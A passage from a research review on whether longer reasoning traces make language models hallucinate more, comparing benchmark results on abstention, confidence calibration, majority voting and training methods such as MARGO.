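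The comparison counts only questions on which a wrong answer appeared or disappeared, so it leaves out abstentions that became right answers. Those matter for judging whether the extra attempts were worthwhile, but the accuracy curves are nearly flat, so there cannot have been many more of them than right answers lost. A model can also give different replies to the same question at the same setting, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how often that happened. Random variation might explain some of the individual changes, but not a 25-point rise in the total.

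### Reasoning that a small budget cuts off

Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer wrong answers with a thinking budget of 256 tokens than with larger budgets because it often ran out of tokens before it had considered any answer, and then abstained. One SimpleQA question asks how much bond Jeffrey Epstein posted at a Florida jail in July 2006. With 256 tokens, the model was still planning how to look for the figure when its reasoning stopped, and it replied that it did not know. With 512 tokens, it finished reasoning and answered $2 million, but the correct figure was $3,000.

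FRAMES questions need several steps. At the smallest budget, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on 25.6% of them, against 41.2% for Flash, so it more often answered with its reasoning unfinished, as it did on the question about Princess Diana and the prime minister. A larger budget therefore reduced its wrong answers, mostly by correcting them. When the budget rose from 256 to 512 tokens, 71.5% of the replies that stopped being wrong became right.

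A tight budget can therefore produce more abstentions or more wrong answers, depending on what a model does when it reaches the limit. Flash's rising hallucination ratio is also weak evidence about long reasoning, because much of the rise came from letting the model finish a short trace.

### Majority voting

Zhao and colleagues tested majority voting with 1, 5, 10 and 15 samples per question on SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric, using five models at fixed reasoning settings.

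Accuracy hardly changed with longer reasoning. For o3-mini, it stayed the same while reasoning tokens increased more than 15-fold. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B each gained about one point from the first five samples and nothing after that. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained more, but only four points on SimpleQA from 15 times the computation.

Unlike longer traces, voting reduced wrong answers in every model. The hallucination ratio fell by 8 points for GPT-5 mini, around 5 for o3-mini and over 15 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The next table covers questions that a model got wrong with one sample but not with 15, and shows the percentage on which the vote produced an abstention. On the rest, the vote produced the right answer.

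| Model | SimpleQA | FACTS Parametric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 73.9 | 85.5 |
| o3-mini | 79.6 | 86.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.7 | 99.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 92.6 | 98.6 |

Voting probably has this effect because abstentions all count as the same answer, while wrong guesses split the vote among different answers. Suppose a model is asked for a date 15 times, abstains six times and spreads the other nine answers over four years. No year is likely to get six votes, so abstention will probably win. Abstention also wins if one of the years is right but appears only twice. Sampling many answers makes a right one more likely to appear somewhere, as Gekhman and colleagues showed with pass@*k*, but a majority vote selects it only if the model produces it often.

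Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected two thirds of these errors on FACTS Parametric. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned more of the answers, because the questions resemble search queries and Google's models may do better on those.

Longer traces and majority voting both use more computation and leave accuracy nearly unchanged, but they usually move the answer rate in opposite directions. The effect on hallucination therefore depends on how a developer uses the computation as well as how much they use.

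### Questions about things that do not exist

Jung and Gonen (2026) reported an apparently contrary result in *PHANTOMBENCH*. They recombined parts of real terms and names to make more than 62,000 invented ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", then discarded any that appeared in a reference collection of over 2.3 trillion tokens of text. For each remaining entry, they asked models whether it existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place.

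A question that assumes an invented thing is real has no right answer, so every attempt is an error and the hallucination ratio equals the answer rate. The test therefore measures a model's willingness to answer separately from its knowledge. Models also behaved similarly on invented things and on real but rare ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and data set, abstention rates on invented and rare things had a correlation of 0.755, compared with 0.322 for invented and common things.

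Jung and Gonen found that reasoning models answered more of these questions than other models did. When asked what an invented term meant, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B treated it as real 67% of the time, and gpt-oss-20b at low effort did so 55% of the time. The rate was 9% to 55% for five of the six small non-reasoning models in their main tests, but the sixth, Gemma 3 12B, treated the term as real 87% of the time, more than any reasoning model. None of these comparisons is between the same model with reasoning on and off, so they show little about the effect of reasoning.

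Jung and Gonen tested reasoning length on only one model, gpt-oss-20b, at low and medium effort. Medium effort produced fewer errors on every type of question, which seems to contradict the 25-point rise that Zhao and colleagues found for the same model on SimpleQA. But many medium-effort traces hit the token limit before the model answered, and Jung and Gonen left these out. The table shows the results for invented terms. Its last column gives the range of possible error rates, from the rate if all the unfinished replies were abstentions to the rate if they were all errors.

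| Question about the term | Errors at low effort (%) | Errors at medium effort, finished replies (%) | Replies finished at medium effort (%) | Possible error rate at medium effort, all replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 4.1 | 2.4 | 97.9 | 2–4 |
| What does it mean? | 54.8 | 41.0 | 80.5 | 33–53 |
| When did it originate? | 55.0 | 30.5 | 51.0 | 16–65 |
| Where did it originate? | 72.7 | 43.9 | 24.5 | 11–86 |

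The meaning of terms is the only case where medium effort is clearly better than low effort whatever the missing replies would have been. For invented names of events, places and works, the range of possible medium-effort results includes the low-effort result on all four question types. The finished replies may also be unrepresentative, because a model that quickly concludes that a term is invented can stop, while one that keeps searching for a meaning may run out of tokens. At high effort, no more than 27% of replies finished on any question type, so Jung and Gonen did not report error rates. Their results are too incomplete to show whether longer reasoning increases wrong answers about invented things.

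The wording of the question had a much clearer effect. Across the whole set, the six main models treated an invented thing as real an average of 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed and 33.4% when asked what it meant. They often had enough information to doubt that the thing existed, but accepted that it did when the question presupposed it.

### Worlds that the model can see

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested hallucination in a different sense. It gave models a description of a small simulated world, a chess position or the record of a software agent's session in a terminal, and asked questions about it. A program or a fixed answer key checked the replies. Because the prompt supplies the information, these tests measure how faithfully a model reads and reasons about it, not whether the model can recall a fact.

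Reasoning made almost no difference to the overall error rate in the simulated worlds, which are grids of rooms and objects, but it made a large difference in chess. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers, and the chess figures come from positions without misleading notation.

| Test | Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid worlds | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
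| Grid worlds | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| Chess | Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 24.7 |
| Chess | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.7 | 19.8 |
| Chess | GPT-5.4-mini | 60.9 | 22.4 |
| Chess | GPT-5.5 | 48.3 | 0.3 |

In the grid worlds, reasoning led both Claude models to make fewer mistakes in reading what was in front of them but more in predicting the consequences of an action, a difference hidden by the averages. Opus 4.6's error rate on these predictions rose from 20.1% to 25.2%. Liu and colleagues suspect that a longer trace gives the model more chances to invent plausible intermediate steps, though they did not test this.

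The terminal test comes closest to measuring abstention, because about a fifth of its questions ask whether the record supports a claim, and the right answer may be that the record cannot settle the matter. Reasoning raised the overall accuracy of both models that Liu and colleagues tested at several effort levels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose steadily from 79.2% without reasoning to 86.2% at the highest setting, and GPT-5.5 gained over eight points. But on the questions about the limits of the evidence, GPT-5.5 did worse at low, medium and extra high effort than with no reasoning, and did best at high effort, with 84.3%. This erratic pattern is some evidence that reasoning can make a model less willing to say that it cannot tell, even when it improves the model's other answers.

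### Reasoning models and the models they came from

In 2025 the debate was mostly about whether reasoning models hallucinated more than their predecessors. DeepSeek reported that its reasoning model R1 did better on SimpleQA than its predecessor, while OpenAI reported more hallucination in o3 than in the earlier o1. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to explain these differences by comparing reasoning models with the models they were built from, or with closely related models, on SimpleQA and TriviaQA.

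The results depended on how developers had trained the models. Models that first learned from worked examples of long reasoning and then trained by reinforcement learning beat their comparison models on both question sets. DeepSeek-R1, for example, got 28.5% of SimpleQA right, against 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Models that skipped the worked examples mostly did worse than their comparison models. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero did far worse, with 15.5% accuracy on TriviaQA against 45.4% for its base model. Models that only imitated a stronger model's reasoning traces also tended to lose accuracy. DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 47.2% on TriviaQA, compared with 63.2% for the original.

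The training also affected how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy, which matters for deciding when to answer. Yao and colleagues asked each question ten times and used the share of samples that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.146 in the base model to 0.12 in GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had gone through both stages of training. It rose from 0.110 in the base model to 0.183 in Qwen3-14B, which had only imitated other models' traces.

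Like other comparisons of trained and base models, these do not isolate the effect of reasoning length, and in some pairs the comparison model was not the one the developer had started from. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train the models and could not control for differences in training data. They also measured hallucination by accuracy alone, so a model that learned to abstain more would appear to hallucinate more. Their only comparison with identical weights, Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on and off, showed gains of 0.9 points on SimpleQA and 4.0 on TriviaQA.

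### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that models hallucinate because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues see their own results as evidence for this. If a benchmark counts only accuracy, a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing. A model with a probability *p* of answering correctly therefore earns *p* points on average by guessing, so guessing is better than abstaining even when *p* is one in a thousand.

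Under other scoring rules, a model needs a higher chance of being right before answering improves its score. On the AA-Omniscience index (right answers minus wrong ones), an attempt with probability *p* of being right adds *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, so answering helps only if *p* is above 50%. The F-score has a lower threshold. One more attempt adds 2*p* to its numerator on average and one to its denominator, which raises a score of *F* only if *p* is greater than *F*/2. A model with an F-score of 52% gains on average from any answer that has more than a 26% chance of being right.

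These rules give conflicting results for the invented model above. With longer reasoning, its accuracy rises from 35% to 37%, but its index falls from 20 to 4 and its F-score from 46.7% to 43.5%. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy, wrong answers and abstentions together, so that readers can distinguish a model that recalls more facts from one that guesses more often.

Instructions can partly counteract guessing. When Zhao and colleagues removed the request to answer only when sure, Qwen3-8B's hallucination ratio on SimpleQA exceeded 90%, compared with 30% at its normal reasoning length with the request, and the ratios of o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash exceeded 70%. For Qwen3-8B, removing that one sentence from the prompt raised the ratio by more than twice as much as the largest increase they report from longer reasoning, which was 25 points for gpt-oss-20b.

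Scoring rules, however, do not explain why trace length matters. An accuracy-only benchmark rewards a guess just as much after 300 tokens as after 3,000, and gpt-oss-20b received the same instruction to abstain at every effort level. Something in the longer traces made it more likely to answer.

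## How a reasoning trace builds confidence in a wrong answer

At high effort, gpt-oss-20b answered many questions that it had declined at low effort, and many of the new answers were wrong. Zhao and colleagues read some of its traces, and in the cases they describe, the model became more confident in a guess without finding real evidence for it.

### One question at two effort levels

One SimpleQA question asks what year John Mylopoulos, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, became a Fellow of the AI society AAAI. The reference answer is 1993. The prompt told the model to answer only if it was sure.

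At low effort, gpt-oss-20b wrote a few lines. It considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, leaned towards 2012, noted that it was uncertain and replied that it did not know.

At high effort, the model started with 2008 and 2004, then wrote that AAAI had named its first Fellows in 2001. That cannot be right if Mylopoulos became one in 1993, and it ruled out the correct answer. Every year the model considered after that was later than 2001. It first raised 2005 as a question, then wrote that AAAI had recognised him "maybe in 2005". Next it wrote a full sentence giving that year, in quotation marks, and said it remembered reading it. It then described an entry on his CV and wrote that it recalled seeing his name in the list of Fellows on AAAI's website, though it had access to neither. Several times it repeated the instruction to answer only when sure, then added another supposed memory. By the end it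 was "fairly sure it's 2005", and it gave that answer.

The trace contains signs that the model invented these memories. It lists members of the supposed first group of Fellows three times, and the names change each time. The year 2005 never appears in the low-effort trace, which we would not expect if the weights linked Mylopoulos strongly to that year.

Zhao and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They give two more examples. In the question about Jeffrey Epstein's bond, Gemini 2.5 Flash had no search tool, but it described a mental search in which CNN, *The New York Times* and court documents all gave the figure as $2 million. The other example is a FRAMES question about the main villain of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* released ten years before it. *Wonderlands* came out in 2022, so the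 answer comes from *Borderlands 2*, released in 2012. gpt-oss-20b assumed that *Wonderlands* came out in 2024 at both effort levels. At low effort it mentioned *Borderlands 2* several times, rejected it because the dates did not fit, and abstained. At high effort it chose a game from 2014, made up a plot and attributed it to Wikipedia, and answered with a villain called "The Ark".

The researchers picked these traces as illustrations, so the traces show that a model's reasoning can increase its confidence in a wrong answer, but not how often this happens.

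### Why a guess starts to count as evidence

Once "2005" is in the trace, the model processes it like the question and the rest of the text, and nothing marks it as a guess. In ordinary writing, a year that appears several times beside a person's name and an award is usually correct. A model trained on such writing is therefore likely to assign "2005" a higher probability after each mention.

Suppose a model gives 2005 a 10% chance of being the right year, or odds of 1 to 9. It then consults five independent sources that all give 2005, each of which is twice as likely to do so when that year is right as when it is wrong. Each source doubles the odds, which rise to 32 to 9, or a probability of 78%. But if the model writes five "memories" of 2005 only because it has already guessed 2005, they would appear whether or not the year was right, so they carry no information and the probability should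 stay at 10%. A model that treats them as independent sources still reaches 78%. The information-theoretic limit on what a trace can add doesn't prevent this, because it applies to accuracy and not to confidence.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, turn this idea into a simple model. The language model draws a first guess *h*₀ from its weights and then generates each reasoning token *R*ₜ from

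P(*R*ₜ | *q*, *h*₀, *R*₁, …, *R*ₜ₋₁),

where *q* is the question. They assume that tokens that agree with *h*₀ are more likely than tokens that contradict it, and that confidence grows with the amount of agreement. Confidence then rises with length, while the first guess alone determines whether the answer is right. They acknowledge that real models can change their minds partway through.

Their experiment does not support their account well. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions at several reasoning budgets. Its calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.104 with about 128 tokens and only 0.015 with about 2,048, whereas their account predicts that the gap should eventually grow. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget. These results can't both be right, because calibration error can never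 be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy.

Better evidence comes from models that answer questions about images. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on average, reasoning raised the probability these models gave to their answers. It also reports that longer traces went with lower confidence, in line with earlier work linking long traces to hard questions. The paper attributes the rise in confidence to traces converging on a conclusion, which makes the final answer likely before the model states it. If so, a trace that settles on one candidate early can make a model overconfident, while a long trace that keeps several open need not.

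A model's stated confidence may also be a poor guide to how well it has retrieved a fact, so it can say it is "fairly sure" without a successful lookup. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compared the network components that produce stated confidence with those that retrieve facts. The confidence components were concentrated in the middle and late layers, while factual retrieval followed a longer path through earlier and middle layers. Adjusting just the ten most important confidence components made stated confidence much more accurate.

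### Where the wrong answer first appears

Zhao and colleagues also measured where in gpt-oss-20b's traces the final wrong answer first appeared. On SimpleQA, it appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, the figures were 68.2% and 26.3%. In a sample of ten wrong answers per effort level, the high-effort traces repeated the answer more times after it first appeared, often with invented details.

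Although the percentage is lower at high effort, the model guesses later, because its high-effort traces on SimpleQA were more than eight times as long. For example, the wrong answer would first appear around token 46 of a 100-token low-effort trace and around token 138 of an 800-token high-effort trace. The model would then write about 660 more tokens at high effort, compared with 54 at low effort. This still fits the confirmation-bias account, because most of the extra tokens come after the guess.

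The measurements have two weaknesses. Many of the high-effort errors were on questions that the model had declined at low effort, so the two averages cover partly different questions. Zhao and colleagues also report positions only for wrong answers. A model may also mention a right answer early and keep returning to it, and then repetition would not distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

### False facts in the trace

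Gekhman and colleagues also tested how much it matters when a model recalls a false fact. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check, one at a time, the facts they had extracted from its traces. The checker could decline to judge vague statements. On a small sample, human reviewers agreed with almost all of its verdicts. The researchers discarded traces that stated no facts or whose facts the checker could not verify, and split the rest into those with only correct facts and those with at least one false one.

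On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of traces containing only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces containing a false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Part of this gap reflects the difficulty of the questions. Suppose a model answers an easy question 100 times. False facts appear in 10 of the traces, and 80% of the answers are right whether or not the trace contains one. The model also answers a hard question 100 times. False facts appear in 90 of those traces, and 10% of the answers are right either way. Across both questions, 73% of the traces without false facts lead to a right answer, compared with only 17% of the traces with them, even though false facts made no difference on either question.

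Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared traces with and without a false fact within each question. They kept questions with at least ten traces of each kind, and dropped those that the model always got right or always got wrong. For each question, they plotted accuracy with a false fact against accuracy without one. If false facts did no harm, the points should lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. If the fitted line passes close to zero, a question that the model gets right 50% of the time with correct facts would be answered correctly about 42% of the time with a false one. This effect is much smaller than the combined figures suggest, because the comparison no longer mixes easy questions with hard ones.

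Even this smaller effect may be overstated. Random error in the horizontal values of a graph flattens a fitted line, and here some of those values come from as few as ten traces. Suppose accuracy averages 50% and varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, and every question has only ten traces without false facts. The slope would then be about 0.85 even if false facts had no effect on accuracy. Most questions presumably had more traces than that, so the real distortion should be smaller, but the average difference in accuracy across the same questions would be a safer measure than the slope.

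A model may also start from the wrong candidate, invent facts to fit it, and then give the wrong answer, as gpt-oss-20b did with 2005. In that case, correcting the invented facts would not necessarily change the answer.

### Right answers that reasoning overturns

Reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer on a question it would have got right immediately. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call this thinking-induced hallucination in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*. They ran five sizes of Qwen3 on TriviaQA with reasoning off and on, and sorted the questions into four groups by whether each of the two answers was right. The table gives the percentage of questions in each group. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of questions answered correctly without reasoning that the model got wrong with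 reasoning.

| Qwen3 model | Wrong both times | Wrong directly, right with reasoning | Right directly, wrong with reasoning | Right both times | Right direct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 63.0 | 12.3 | 5.4 | 19.3 | 22 |
| 4B | 48.1 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 34.0 | 15 |
| 8B | 36.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 44.7 | 14 |
| 14B | 30.4 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 52.4 | 11 |
| 32B | 28.6 | 10.2 | 6.3 | 54.9 | 10 |

Reasoning corrected more answers than it spoiled at every model size, but it changed many answers in both directions. The 8B model gained 4.2 points overall because reasoning corrected its answers to 11.7% of the questions and spoiled its answers to 7.5%. On Natural Questions, its gains and losses were nearly equal, at 9.4% and 8.1%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, no model lost more than 1.8%. A mathematics problem contains the information needed to check each step, while a question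 about a fact usually doesn't.

For example, when asked which country administers Christmas Island, Qwen3 correctly answered Australia without reasoning. With reasoning, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. The traces that turned right answers into wrong ones often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". In these cases the model seems to have first lost confidence in the right answer, whereas in the Mylopoulos trace it became more confident in a wrong one.

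This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning seldom turned right answers into wrong ones. But they compared short traces with long ones, while Wang and colleagues compared answers given with and without a trace. Wang and colleagues also counted abstentions as wrong, so in some of their "hallucinations" the model may have reasoned and then said it did not know.

Chance probably explains some of the movement too. The models' answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a question that a model gets right half the time will often change groups whether or not the model reasons. The researchers made a stricter comparison when they chose questions for training. They had Qwen3-4B answer about 76,500 TriviaQA questions six times with reasoning and six times without. A question counted as favouring direct answers if the model got at least five more right out of six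 without reasoning than with it, and as favouring reasoning only if the model got all six right with reasoning and none without. Only 5,660 questions, or about 7%, met either criterion. Reasoning therefore reliably helps or hurts on some questions, but large and consistent differences are uncommon.

### Stated confidence and reasoning length

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) has the clearest measurements of overconfidence at different reasoning lengths. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to guess the confidence label (low, medium, high or very high) that scientists had given each of 300 statements in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). A second set of questions asked how strongly the International Agency for Research on Cancer rated the evidence that various substances and exposures cause cancer.

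The model overestimated the climate scientists' confidence by 6% without reasoning and by 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens. On the cancer set, the overestimate rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens. Accuracy on the climate labels rose from 41.7% without reasoning to 45.0% at budgets of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and recovered only to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. With 300 statements, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about three points, so the early gain could be chance, but the later drop is less likely to be.

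This experiment measures the model's estimate of experts' confidence, not its confidence in its own answer. A model that overrates the evidence for a climate finding may still be well calibrated about its own answers. The experiment also tested only one model.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning counterparts on six question sets, and asked each model to place its confidence in its answers in one of ten bands. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. The table shows three of the pairs on TriviaQA and on NonambigQA, a set of Natural Questions with unambiguous answers. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

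| Model | Reasoning | TriviaQA accuracy (%) | TriviaQA calibration error | NonambigQA accuracy (%) | NonambigQA calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | No | 71.8 | 0.129 | 51.7 | 0.297 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | Yes | 72.7 | 0.042 | 49.1 | 0.195 |
| GLM-4 | No | 81.4 | 0.084 | 64.0 | 0.246 |
| GLM-Z1 | Yes | 82.4 | 0.029 | 57.0 | 0.209 |
| EXAONE-3.5 | No | 71.5 | 0.130 | 51.1 | 0.302 |
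| EXAONE-Deep | Yes | 68.7 | 0.104 | 45.2 | 0.288 |

The reasoning models were no more accurate on NonambigQA, but their confidence matched their accuracy better. Qwen2.5-Instruct put more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the top two confidence bands, while R1-Distill-Qwen spread its answers more widely.

Yoon and colleagues also cut traces short at different points and asked for an answer and a confidence level at each. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as their traces went on. In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen gave the right answer, Cleisthenes, at every point. Its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles and rose again when it rejected him. When the researchers removed this kind of checking from the traces, calibration got much worse.

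Most of these pairs compare models with different weights, so the improvement may come partly from training. The exception is Qwen3-32B, which Yoon and colleagues tested with reasoning on and off. Its calibration error on TriviaQA apparently fell from 0.207 to 0.063 with reasoning on. But all 16 figures for Qwen3 with reasoning are identical to those for another model, QwQ, so one set is probably a copying error.

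*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) supports a weaker version of the same conclusion. Models generally estimated their chance of being right more accurately after answering than before, but the improvement was usually modest and was largest in mathematics. *CALIBER* (2026) explains that the two judgments differ because confidence stated beforehand estimates P(correct | question), while confidence stated afterwards can also depend on the trace and the answer. In mathematics, the trace often contains evidence about the answer, such as a check that works.

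The disagreement with Zhao and colleagues may come from the difficulty of the questions. The models in the table answered 69% to 82% of TriviaQA questions correctly, so growing confidence during a trace is usually justified. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b answers only about 4% correctly, and most of the candidates it considers are wrong. Consistent with this explanation, every model in the table was worse calibrated on NonambigQA, the harder set. Trace length may also contribute, since Yoon and colleagues let models reason at their usual length, while Zhao and colleagues studied the effect of making traces much longer. Neither team measured stated confidence on obscure facts at several effort levels, which would be the direct test.

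### Choosing better traces

One remedy is to sample many traces and use only those whose facts are correct. Gekhman and colleagues estimated how much this would help Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Traces used | SimpleQA Verified accuracy (%) | EntityQuestions accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Those that state at least one new fact | 30.2 | 58.4 |
| Those that state facts, all of them correct | 31.3 | 59.8 |

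Choosing traces that state any facts at all accounts for about two thirds of the gain on SimpleQA Verified and about half on EntityQuestions. Checking those facts adds 1.1 and 1.4 points, respectively. The checks relied on web search, and a system that can search could look up the answer directly, so the result is more useful as a target for training. Developers could reward traces for correct facts and then deploy the model without search.

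### Training against the direct answer

Wang and colleagues used a model's own direct answers to teach it when its reasoning does harm. Their method, MARGO, builds on a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers each question several times. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Ordinarily, every answer in the group comes with a reasoning trace, so if all the traces lead to wrong answers, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that group.

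MARGO instead uses six answers with a trace and two without. A right answer scores 1 and any other reply −1, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting. If both direct answers are right and all six reasoned ones are wrong, the average reward is (2 − 6)/8 = −0.5. The reasoned answers are then 0.5 below average and the direct ones 1.5 above it, so training makes those traces less likely. If reasoning does better than direct answering, training makes the traces more likely.

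The table shows average accuracy across six sets of factual questions.

| Method | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 20.29 | 25.72 |
| Always reason | 22.81 | 27.59 |
| Separate classifier decides when to reason | 21.49 | 26.63 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoned answers only | 23.31 | 27.92 |
| MARGO | 25.49 | 29.57 |

The classifier did worse than always reasoning, so it seems hard to tell from the question alone whether a trace will help. MARGO made right answers less likely to turn wrong on the three sets where the researchers checked this for Qwen3-4B. Traces became only 3% to 5% shorter in the 4B model and slightly longer in the 8B one, so MARGO did not work by shortening them. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose slightly for both models. The choice of training questions mattered a good deal. When they were chosen at random, the 4B model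 did about as well as it had before training.

Some of the individual gains look doubtful. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 4.6% to 9.0%, or 44 more right answers out of 1,000. On the full SimpleQA, from which those questions come, it rose from 5.04% to 5.82%, or about 34 more out of 4,326. Unless the model got worse on the remaining questions, differences in grading or chance must account for part of the larger gain.

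An abstention also earns no more reward than a wrong answer, so the reward may encourage guessing, as a benchmark that counts only accuracy can. Wang and colleagues report only accuracy, which would not show an increase in guessing.

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately after reasoning. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that this reduced overconfident errors without lowering accuracy. When the model has not stored the fact, as with Mylopoulos's fellowship, this approach has the better chance of helping, because the model can report low confidence and abstain.

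## Tasks where more computation does help

A model that has not stored a fact and cannot look it up can do no better than abstain. Longer reasoning can help with many other factual questions, sometimes a great deal. The model may have stored all the facts it needs but still have to work out how they fit together, or it may be able to search for the facts it lacks.

### Inference over known facts

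Zhao and colleagues write the answer to such a question as *A* = *f*(*c*, *K*), where *c* is the question, *K* is the background knowledge and *f* is the reasoning that combines them. One question asks who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. Here *K* is her birth year and the terms of Britain's prime ministers, and *f* is the date arithmetic. Gemini 2.5 Pro got this question wrong with a budget of 256 tokens and right with 512. Its weights contained all of *K*, but the smaller budget cut off *f*.

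In *K*, gpt-oss-20b gave the wrong answer to a question about the villain of an earlier game by the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands*. It dated *Wonderlands* to 2024, so subtracting ten years led to the wrong game however careful the reasoning was. At high effort, it raised the correct year, 2022, but rejected it.

Puzzles that need no stored facts are at the other extreme. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on problems about which things are in front of or behind others. The table shows the model's results on the longest problems, in their original form and in a logically equivalent form.

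| Effort | Accuracy, original (%) | Average reasoning tokens, original | Accuracy, equivalent (%) | Average reasoning tokens, equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 64.5 | 3,623 | 53.0 | 910 |
| Medium | 85.0 | 10,230 | 61.5 | 7,412 |
| High | 94.0 | 15,130 | 65.0 | 16,641 |

Accuracy on the original problems was still rising at 15,000 tokens, whereas on factual questions it usually levels off after a few hundred. The equivalent problems gained only 12 points from about 18 times as many tokens, so long reasoning does not guarantee large gains even when the prompt contains every fact needed.

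### Questions that combine several facts

FRAMES lies between these extremes. GPT-5's accuracy on it rose from 14.6% without reasoning to 64.9% at low effort. Medium effort added only three to five points, and high effort added nothing further.

Much of the first jump came from questions that GPT-5 had previously declined to answer. It abstained on 75% of the questions at minimal effort and about 20% at low effort. The share of its attempted answers that were right also rose, from 58% to 81%.

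The gain on FRAMES was more than twice as large as on SimpleQA, but this does not prove that reasoning helps inference more than recall. Suppose a question needs *n* facts, and a model recalls each one independently with probability *r* and combines them correctly with probability *s*, so it answers correctly with probability *s* × *r*ⁿ. If a short reasoning trace raises *r* from 0.6 to 0.8 and *s* stays at 1, accuracy on single-fact questions rises by 20 points, from 60% to 80%. On questions that need three facts, it rises by about 30 points, from 22% to 51%, even though inference has not improved. A trace also lets the model use the result of one lookup to start the next, and FRAMES scores cannot separate these effects.

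Scores on FRAMES plateau early. For gpt-oss-20b, the F-score rose by 5.7 points from low to medium effort and then stayed flat while its reasoning tokens tripled. Most FRAMES questions take a handful of steps, which fit into a few hundred tokens. Once a model has completed them, its remaining errors probably come largely from facts it lacks or misremembers, a limit that the long logic problems don't have.

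### Training small models on borrowed reasoning

Small models can learn to combine facts better by imitating the reasoning traces of larger ones. In *Follow the Path*, Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas (2025) collected traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 on questions that chain several facts together, and kept those that led to a correct answer. They collected a second set using prompts that included a path from a knowledge graph, which is a database of facts in the form (subject, relation, object). Each path linked the subject of the question to the correct answer.

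The paths supply part of *K*. DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of the questions correctly without them and 70% with them, and the average length of its successful traces fell from about 1,040 tokens to 640. The counts of correct answers imply about 3,500 questions without paths and 2,700 with them, so the two percentages don't cover quite the same questions.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned models of various sizes on about 3,900 of these traces and tested the models without the paths. When each model answered once, the smallest models gained most. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters improved its accuracy on one question set by 74.6% relative to a low starting point. The 32-billion-parameter model gained mainly when it could answer repeatedly. Its pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 answers is right, rose by about 6 points on SimpleQA and 16 on ComplexWebQuestions. The training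 traces came from other questions in ComplexWebQuestions.

These comparisons are between a trained model and its base, so they do not show how longer reasoning affects a fixed model. An earlier version of the paper, *Scaling Reasoning can Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, concluded that extra computation and larger token budgets improved factual accuracy by 2% to 8%. This conflicts with the flat curves on SimpleQA less than it seems to, because most of the six question sets require several facts per question.

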